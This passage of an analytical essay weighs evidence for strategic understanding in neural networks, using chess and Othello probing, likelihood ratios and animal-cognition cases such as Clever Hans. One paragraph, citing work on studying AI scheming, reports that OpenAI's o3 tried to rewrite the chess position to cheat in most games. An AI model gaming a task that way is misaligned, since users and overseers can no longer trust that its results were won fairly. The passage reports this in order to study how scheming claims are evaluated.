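To test for this, the researchers took 22,500 puzzles, made a small change to the board in each, such as removing a piece, and ran the network on the changed position. They then copied the activity for one square from that run into a run on the original position. Leela has separate activity for each square, so they could see which squares mattered. In the tenth of the network's 15 layers, replacing the activity for the square where the third move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to take its probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Apart from the changed square and the first move's own square, the most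 sensitive other square would on average have lowered it only to about 37 per cent.

They also found a connection that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the single number that controls it to zero was enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or lower. A simple probe predicted the third move correctly 92 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent when they used the same method on a network with random numbers in place of trained ones.

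This is good evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions. It doesn't show how often, because Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but its look-ahead varies a great deal with the position.

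For strategy, the most interesting gap concerns the second move, which is the opponent's. Disturbing that move's square had no comparable effect of its own, and Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why. They suggest that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, since in 83 per cent of them the opponent moves to the square where the first move landed, typically to capture the piece there. They may well be right, but that would mean the clearest internal evidence of planning comes from positions where the opponent has hardly any choice.

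In later work on Leela, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They found thousands of puzzles where a middle layer had the winning move but the final output was a different move. Nearly half of the puzzles they selected for study ended in checkmate. Look-ahead worked in these positions much as it did in the puzzles Leela solved, but the last layers replaced the winning move, usually a sacrifice, with a quieter move.

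The researchers suspected a learned preference for safe play, so they shifted the network's activity to make it give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions. In a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led Leela to solve 519 it had missed and fail 129 it had solved. Random shifts helped much less.

A human player can also see a sacrifice and not trust it, so these failures don't show that Leela fails to understand the position. But they do mean that finding look-ahead in a network doesn't show that look-ahead determined a particular move. Looking inside the network therefore doesn't solve the problem that arose with written reasons.

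### Levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea, common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three levels of understanding, each requiring its own kind of evidence.

| Level | What the network has to contain | Evidence needed | Main example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One internal feature for a thing, however the input describes it | The feature responds strongly only to that thing, and changing it changes the output | The Golden Gate Bridge, in Claude 3 Sonnet |
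| State of the world | Connections between features that match the facts and, in the more demanding cases, keep up with changes | A probe can read the facts, and editing them changes the output to fit | The board, in Othello-GPT |
| Principled | A compact procedure that covers a whole class of cases | Researchers can isolate the procedure, and it works without the memorised cases | Addition on a circle, in a small network |

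The example of principled understanding comes from arithmetic. Researchers trained a small network to add numbers and start again from zero whenever the total reached 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. A complete table of answers would have 12,769 entries. At first the network memorised the answers in its training examples and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all of the others right. It had learned to treat each number as an angle, with 113 as a full turn, and to combine angles using rules such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. A full turn brings an angle back to the start, so the network never has to subtract 113. By disabling everything except this procedure, the researchers could measure how well it worked alone.

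So a network can start as something like a lookup table and turn into something that follows a rule, which is the same difference as between the table and the rule for Nim. Researchers can watch this change happen inside the network.

None of the experiments on Othello, chess or Leela has shown strategic play reaching that level. Othello-GPT reaches the middle level, but its task involves no strategy. Leela also fits the middle level and is a better case, because it plays to win and uses information about future positions. One could argue for placing Leela higher, because looking ahead is a general procedure. But Jenner and colleagues did not work out what the procedure is, and Cruz found that it depends more heavily on the position than a compact rule covering a whole class of cases should.

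Principled understanding of the repeated prisoner's dilemma has a fairly clear test. Against Tit for Tat, with the usual payoffs, no strategy does better than cooperating if the chance of another round is at least two thirds. Researchers would have to find a part of the network that combines the payoffs with that chance, and show that editing either one makes the network switch from defection to cooperation where it should. The same test would also have to succeed with payoffs that were not in the training text.

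Even a network with such a procedure might not rely on it. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work side by side. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one part estimates that the answer is around 92, and another works out that it ends in 5. Models also contain a procedure for checking whether an argument is logically valid, but parts that respond to the argument's content can override it. A model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit. GPT-4o's trouble with the words "cooperate" and "defect" went away when Ong called the moves X and Y. That trouble might have a similar cause, but Ong examined only the model's answers.

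### What inner evidence leaves open

Evidence of this kind can permanently rule out some explanations. Othello-GPT isn't a table of games, and neither it nor Leela just counts which moves tend to follow which. But the evidence doesn't establish which of the remaining processes amount to understanding. Deep Blue is the clearest example, because people always knew how it worked. Searle and McDermott could agree on every step of its search and still disagree about whether the search had anything to do with thinking. A complete account of Leela would do little to resolve that disagreement.

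Beckmann and Queloz can answer the question because they began with a view of what understanding is. Freeborn similarly concludes that Othello-GPT has an accurate but imperfect model of the board, and he too needs his own theory to get from that to a claim about understanding. Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness can accept every experiment and still reject the conclusion that the machine understands. So can someone who thinks understanding requires words to be connected to the world, although this objection is weaker for Othello, where the board is all there is to refer to.

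Beckmann and Queloz also discuss a sceptic who compares the Othello board to a jet stream in a climate model. An expert can find the jet stream in the model's numbers, but nobody would say the model understands jet streams. Part of their reply is that linear probes can read the board, so the network stores it in a format that makes sense to people. This seems to me the weakest part of the reply, since Block's Martians might understand things while storing everything in a format no human could read. The editing experiments are a better reply because they show that the network uses the board to do something, which is close to what understanding is for anyone who thinks of it as an ability.

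### Bluffing and opponent modelling

Boards and future moves are much easier to look for inside a model than beliefs about another player. A researcher probing for the Othello board knows the right answer for every square, but there is rarely a record of what one player believes about another. Most of the evidence that language models track beliefs or deceive on purpose therefore still comes from what they write and do. Keller and Eisenmann, who review this evidence, say that methods for explaining models from the inside are still far from explaining all of their abilities.

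One of their examples shows how a model's answers can support different conclusions about what happens inside it. In a standard test, someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that is really full of popcorn, and the model has to say what the person thinks is in it. GPT-3.5 passed. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, it often still answered that the person expected chocolate. Ullman concluded that such models probably don't have a theory of mind. But other researchers found that many of these errors disappeared when the prompt stated that a person can see into a transparent bag. They took this to mean that the models could represent beliefs but had failed to infer that the person could see the popcorn.

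Sobotka and colleagues decoded three models' estimates of an opponent from their internal activity, the equivalent of reading the Othello board, and found that the models often failed to act on those estimates. To explain a bluff, researchers would have to find a more complicated estimate, that of what the opponent believes about the model's own hand. In poker, they could train a probe to read that estimate, edit it so that the opponent seems to expect a strong hand, leave the cards and the betting unchanged, and see whether the model bluffs more often. They would also need a check like Garg's, because a probe could score well by inferring the opponent's likely beliefs from the betting record alone.

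## Which behaviour should count as evidence, and how much

Garg's baseline for the Othello probes showed how well a probe could score if the network only remembered who had placed each disc. Moves need a baseline too, because a system can make a good move while doing something much simpler than it seems to be doing. A behaviour supports the claim that a system understands strategy to the degree that it is likelier if the system understands than if the best rival explanation holds. Statisticians call this comparison a likelihood ratio:

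likelihood ratio = P(behaviour, if the system understands) ÷ P(behaviour, if the rival explanation holds)

We update the odds of understanding against the rival explanation by multiplying them by this ratio. A ratio of 10 turns even odds into ten to one in favour of understanding, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The comparison is useful only if "understands" means something that affects play. Suppose that a system understands games if it can work out the best move from the payoffs and the other player's likely responses, in unfamiliar games as well as familiar ones. One rival explanation is that the system has memorised a correct rule for when cooperation pays in the prisoner's dilemma, but couldn't work out a rule for another game. Another is that it simply copies what people usually do in similar texts. The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the calculation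 works.

| Behaviour | If the system understands | If it has a memorised rule | If it imitates blindly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates in a long game | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Switches to defection at the right threshold | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Finds the best move in at least eight of ten disguised new games | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Cooperation in a long game barely separates the explanations, since textbooks recommend it and most people do it. Its ratio is 1 against the memorised rule and about 1.1 against imitation. Switching at the right threshold has a ratio of 16 against imitation, but still only 1 against the memorised rule, which gives the same threshold. Success in the new games has a ratio of 14 against both. (The 0.05 is roughly what guessing would achieve. In games with two moves, a coin-tosser gets at least eight out of ten right about 5.5 per cent of the time.)

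Someone who starts by giving the three explanations equal chances should put understanding at 35 per cent after the cooperation, 49 per cent after the switch and 93 per cent after the new games. Someone who starts with understanding at 1 per cent, and splits the rest evenly between the rivals, should end at 21 per cent. Both give the evidence the same weight, so they disagree about the machine only because they started with different probabilities. This probably explains much of the real dispute.

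Failing the new games would be weaker evidence than passing them. It would cut the odds of understanding to about a third, because in this example a system that understands still fails three times in ten, perhaps by misreading the prompt. The calculation also treats the tests as independent under any given explanation. Ten more threshold tests with the same payoffs would add almost no evidence, since a model that had memorised the rule would pass them all.

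Critics have to state the rival explanation before the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes a dispute about whether chimpanzees know what others are thinking. Some researchers attributed each success to a learned rule of behaviour, and their opponents objected that this account "predicted" new findings only after someone had made them. Suppose a critic says that a model has memorised some threshold, without saying which of twenty equally likely values it is. The right value then has a probability of only 0.05 under that explanation. The critic can raise this to 1 by naming the value after seeing where the model switches, but that is fitting the explanation to the result.

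Ratios can also change over time. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall that Descartes considered using words aptly in endlessly varied circumstances the only reliable outward sign of thought. This was reasonable when no machine could do it. A machine without understanding then had almost no chance of explaining a bluff well, so a good explanation would have been strong evidence of understanding. A language model may be likely to explain one well whether it understands or not, which pushes the ratio towards 1.

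### A horse that seemed to add

Psychologists who study animals have dealt with this problem for more than a century. In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, and his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught him to calculate. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans* (1911), describes 108 tests with a blinder. Hans was right 82 per cent of the time when he could see the questioner and 24 per cent when he couldn't.

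In 39 of those tests nobody could be sure whether Hans had seen the questioner, and he got 72 per cent of them right. Von Osten counted such cases as ones where the horse could not see the person asking. By that method, Hans would have been right in 53 per cent of the tests where he supposedly saw no one, and he would have seemed not to need a visual cue.

Pfungst discovered that questioners were unintentionally cueing Hans. They bent forward slightly after asking a question, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly at the right number, which stopped it. Pfungst then gave false cues on purpose. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but didn't move until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results. A horse watching for the cue would be far more likely to answer 14 than a horse that could add.

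The horse's ordinary mistakes also fitted this explanation. Hans gave one tap too many if the questioner moved slightly late, and one too few if the questioner moved slightly early. Sometimes the cue came just as Hans was lowering his foot, and he pulled it back, which looked as if he had caught his own mistake.

A prompt can cue a language model in much the same way. In Payne's nuclear games, the labels that marked the opponent's bluffs may have done this. Following Pfungst's method, a researcher could put wrong labels on some turns and see whether the model's judgement followed the labels or the record.

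### Washoe and the swan

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned to use 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". This looks like the invention of a word, but its value as evidence depends on how many other pairs of signs she made. If a sympathetic trainer would find one random pair in a thousand apt, a chimpanzee that made 20,000 random pairs would produce about twenty that seemed worth reporting.

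*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) recounts how research on ape sign language collapsed. Herbert Terrace recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. Nim's most famous "sentence" was sixteen signs long but used only five different signs, and their order suggested that he was simply signing until someone gave him an orange.

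Summerfield and colleagues draw on this history to advise researchers who study whether AI systems scheme. They recommend reporting how often a striking behaviour occurred and in what circumstances, and using control conditions that could reveal a more ordinary explanation. In one of their cases, researchers had reported that two models often cheated against a strong chess program, but their definition of cheating included making an unexpected move, which might simply be a bad one. The claim holds for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position in 74 per cent of games, but is weaker for DeepSeek's R1, which did so in 8 per cent.

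The advice applies to most of the famous quotations from strategic models. Payne's three models wrote so much about strategy that anyone who searches the text will find some shrewd remarks. Claude's remark that an escalation exploited its opponent's miscalculation would be much better evidence if Payne had counted how often Claude made such diagnoses and how often they were right.

### Morgan's canon

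The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had a dog that opened a gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog had first lifted the latch by accident, although it later seemed to understand latches. In 1894 Morgan proposed that nobody should explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough, a principle now called Morgan's canon. People who dismiss a model's good play as mere recall often reason this way.

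When two explanations predict a behaviour equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1, so preferring the explanation that invokes the lower mental process requires some other reason. Simplicity is a poor one. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Morgan himself warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". Different kinds of simplicity can also conflict. If chimpanzees learn about causes as humans do, their minds contain an extra process, but evolution may have needed fewer changes to produce the two species.

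The canon is easier to defend when researchers already know that the lower process is present. Language models recall some of their training text, so it is fair to ask researchers to rule out recall before they claim anything more. Recall of human commentary can't explain KataGo's play, because KataGo never read any. Sceptics also need a reason for treating their explanation as the default, as the philosophers Andrews and Huss argue in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes.

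*Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon* (Clatterbuck and Sober, 2025) defends the reasoning that led Morgan to the principle. He assumed that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. On those assumptions, a behaviour that the lower faculty already produces can't explain why the higher one would have evolved.

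A trained network need not fit the assumption about lower faculties, because it can lose a lower process and keep a higher one. The small network that learned to add on a circle first memorised answers, the lower process, and then found a general procedure, the higher one. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that the memorised answers kept interfering with the procedure until later training removed them.

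### Patterns of error

Clever Hans's mistakes revealed more than his correct answers did, and some researchers now design experiments around this idea, which they call signature testing. They check whether an animal succeeds, but they also look for the errors, limits and biases that one explanation predicts and others don't.

New Caledonian crows can drop stones down a tube to collapse a platform and release food. *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* gives three possible explanations. A crow may be using the stone to extend its reach, and letting go when the stone turns out to be too short. It may have learned that touching the platform with its beak brings food, and then applied this to objects. Or it may understand that contact makes the platform collapse. Success fits all three explanations, but a crow that understood what makes the platform collapse would presumably pay attention to the stone's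 weight, and the crows did not do so when they began dropping stones.

Strategy offers similar tests. Against Tit for Tat, with the usual payoffs, cooperating earns on average 3*q* − 2 more points than defecting once, where *q* is the chance of another round. That is 0.7 points when *q* is 0.9 but only 0.1 when *q* is 0.7. A player that compares the two options imprecisely should make most of its mistakes when *q* is near two thirds, where the options earn almost the same. A model that prefers whichever option comes first will make just as many mistakes when the wrong choice loses more points. Both might choose correctly 80 per cent of the time, so a researcher who recorded only the total would see no difference.

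*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* recommends that researchers specify which patterns of behaviour will count as evidence before they build a test, including what should happen when the task gets harder or an opponent becomes hostile. This would stop them from choosing a flattering pattern afterwards.

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* suggests that if an AI system makes the same mistakes as six-year-olds or pigeons, its design and training may help explain why the children or pigeons make them. This inference is harder to draw for language models, because their training text is full of human mistakes. The model's last-round defections in Bin Tareaf's experiments looked human, but it had probably copied the habit, so they are weak evidence about whether it reasons as people do.

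### When a failure is not an inability

A test can also make a capable system look incapable. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers readily doubt a language model's successes but seldom its failures. With people, researchers question both, since a student may pass by cheating or fail because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf call the habit of always taking a model's failure as proof of inability "auxiliary oversight", because it overlooks auxiliary factors, which are causes of failure unrelated to the ability being tested.

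The format of the task is one such cause. Researchers tested whether models track grammar in two ways. They asked the models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence, and they compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The models often did better on the second test, because answering a question about grammar takes an additional skill. In another comparison, people had received instructions and practice while the models had received neither. Once the prompt included a few examples, the models did as well as the people or better.

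A model can also fail a problem when it has to answer at once, but solve it after writing intermediate steps. Pal and colleagues made their models answer with a single letter, which may partly explain why Claude and Llama did not adjust their play to the chance of the match ending. A third cause of failure is interference, as when memorised answers disrupted the adding network's general procedure.

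Defenders of a model can offer an excuse like these for any failure, so the excuse needs testing too. Researchers should change the suspected factor without changing the logic of the game, and see whether the model plays better. The change must not supply the answer, as Yang's hint about random play did. Akata and colleagues only asked GPT-4 to forecast the other player's move before choosing its own. GPT-4 then played better, and since it still had to work out how to use the forecast, the improvement is fairly good evidence of an ability it hadn't been using.

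A player may also score low because it is unwilling to do something it is able to do. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* describes an experiment in which two hundred pheasant chicks attempted three foraging tasks. Chicks that did well on one task did not consistently do well on the others, which suggested that the scores mainly reflected motivation. Similarly, if a model loses territory in a strategy game because it won't start a nuclear war, its low score doesn't show that it lacks ability.

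People also tend to compare machines with an idealised human. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) calls this "anthropofabulation", a term from the philosopher Cameron Buckner, and argues that human errors under matched conditions may have to count too. Few people would meet the standard of never making an illegal move, which Balogh and Jelasity set for their chess models.

Millière and Rathkopf call the remaining bias "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a method unlike the human one can't amount to real competence. They reply that competence depends on whether the method is general. A model that adds by an unfamiliar but general procedure can add, while one that looks up memorised sums cannot. This seems right for competence, but it won't persuade someone who defines understanding by a particular inner process. That person still has to explain why the process matters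 if another one works just as widely.

### Seven kinds of behaviour

| Behaviour | Best rival explanation | Control that would exclude it | What failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | Luck, weak opponents, or another program doing the planning | Many matches, varied opponents, simple programs for comparison, and the model playing alone | Little, until researchers know what the player was trying to achieve |
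| Sensitivity to incentives | A memorised rule, or a reaction to words and large numbers | Payoff changes that reverse the best move, mixed with changes that should make no difference | The model does not use the payoffs, provided that it had a clear goal |
| Opponent modelling that changes play | Repeating whatever won last, or reading labels in the prompt | Opponents with the same last move but different habits, and some false labels | No view of the opponent, or a view that the model doesn't use; a separate forecast tells which |
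| Action consistent with stated belief | Chance, or a belief written to fit the move | Separate requests for belief and move, over many beliefs on both sides of the threshold | The model acts on something else, or can't work out the best response |
| Transfer | Recognising a known game behind the disguise | New games in which the familiar answer is wrong | Dependence on memory or wording, if the model can state the new rules correctly |
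| Resistance to exploitation | Random or very cautious play | An opponent trained against the system, plus weak opponents that a good player would exploit | A gap in its knowledge, and a wide one if training on examples doesn't close it |
| Recognising its own errors | Agreeing with any criticism | Challenges to good moves as well as bad ones | The model can't check its own play, or has no reason to |

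Winning is the weakest evidence of understanding. A chess tablebase wins by looking up moves, and Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero won at Diplomacy because of its planning program, not its conversation. Sensitivity to incentives is better evidence, but only when a model also ignores changes that shouldn't matter. Gemini switched almost entirely to defection in Payne and Alloui-Cros's short matches, but this is less impressive because Huynh and colleagues found that multiplying every payoff by the same number can change how models play.

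Several of the rival explanations would lead a system to pass one test and fail another, so a combination of results is better evidence than a single result. A player that chooses more or less at random in rock, paper, scissors, as Riemer and colleagues' Llama 2 model did, can't be exploited but gains nothing from a weak opponent. A player that repeats its last winning move beats an opponent that always plays rock, then loses to one that notices the habit. If a system exploits the weak opponent and also holds out against one trained to beat it, neither random play nor repetition explains its results. KataGo had been beating weaker opponents for years before Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested it against opponents trained to beat it.

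Kingston and colleagues found that small models' actions only weakly matched their beliefs, and Sobotka and colleagues found that models often did worse than their own beliefs allowed. Tests of transfer to a new game give the highest ratios, as in the worked example, but only if the remembered answer is wrong in the new game. Bin Tareaf's altered ultimatum game meets that condition, and only one of the twelve models he tested set its cut-off correctly.

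The experiments offer the least evidence on whether models recognise their own errors. The closest test is probably the one by Mancoridis and colleagues, in which models graded their own answers. Suppose a model admits a mistake 90 per cent of the time when someone challenges a bad move, but also 80 per cent of the time when someone challenges a good one. An admission is then only about 1.1 times as likely after a bad move as after a good one (0.9/0.8), so it is weak evidence that the move was bad. If the model gives in to only 10 per cent of the challenges to good moves, an admission is 9 times as likely after a bad move. An apology by itself is very weak evidence, because people often apologise out of politeness and the training text contains many such apologies.

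How much evidence is enough depends on what people will do with the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jonathan Birch's argument that when research on animals informs policy, researchers should set their standard of proof by the consequences of being wrong. Suppose that wrongly trusting a model as a strategic adviser does nine times as much harm as wrongly ignoring it. Trusting it then makes sense only if the probability that it understands is above 90 per cent. For someone who fears being outmanoeuvred by the model, wrongly ignoring it might be nine times as harmful, and precautions would make sense above 10 per cent. The two people in the worked example, who put the probability at 93 and 21 per cent, would disagree about using the model as an adviser, but both would take precautions.

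### What no pattern of play can show

All seven behaviours bear directly on understanding if understanding is an ability, because the tests sample that ability. If it also requires the right inner process, the tests can only rule out processes that would have played differently. When two processes play alike in every test, the likelihood ratio between them is 1 however many tests there are, so researchers have to look inside the system to tell them apart.

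Moves in a game are even less useful for showing whether a model connects words to what they refer to. In a game played through text, a model that connects "betrayal" to real betrayals would make the same moves as a model that uses the word only to name an option in the game. Tasks outside the game, such as Bender and Koller's request for help with a bear, might distinguish the two.

Behaviour can't show conscious grasp either, for a related reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Brian Keeley distinguishes the mistake of crediting an animal with a quality it happens to lack from the mistake of crediting it with one it could not possibly have. Some critics think that calling a machine conscious is the second kind of mistake, and no behaviour could change their minds. Others think a machine might be conscious, and for them the ratio depends on how likely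 good play is without consciousness. Nobody has a theory that gives that probability. Searle thought a machine could play winning chess with no conscious grasp of the game. If such a machine could also explain its moves and admit its mistakes as well as a conscious player could, each of these behaviours would have a ratio of 1.
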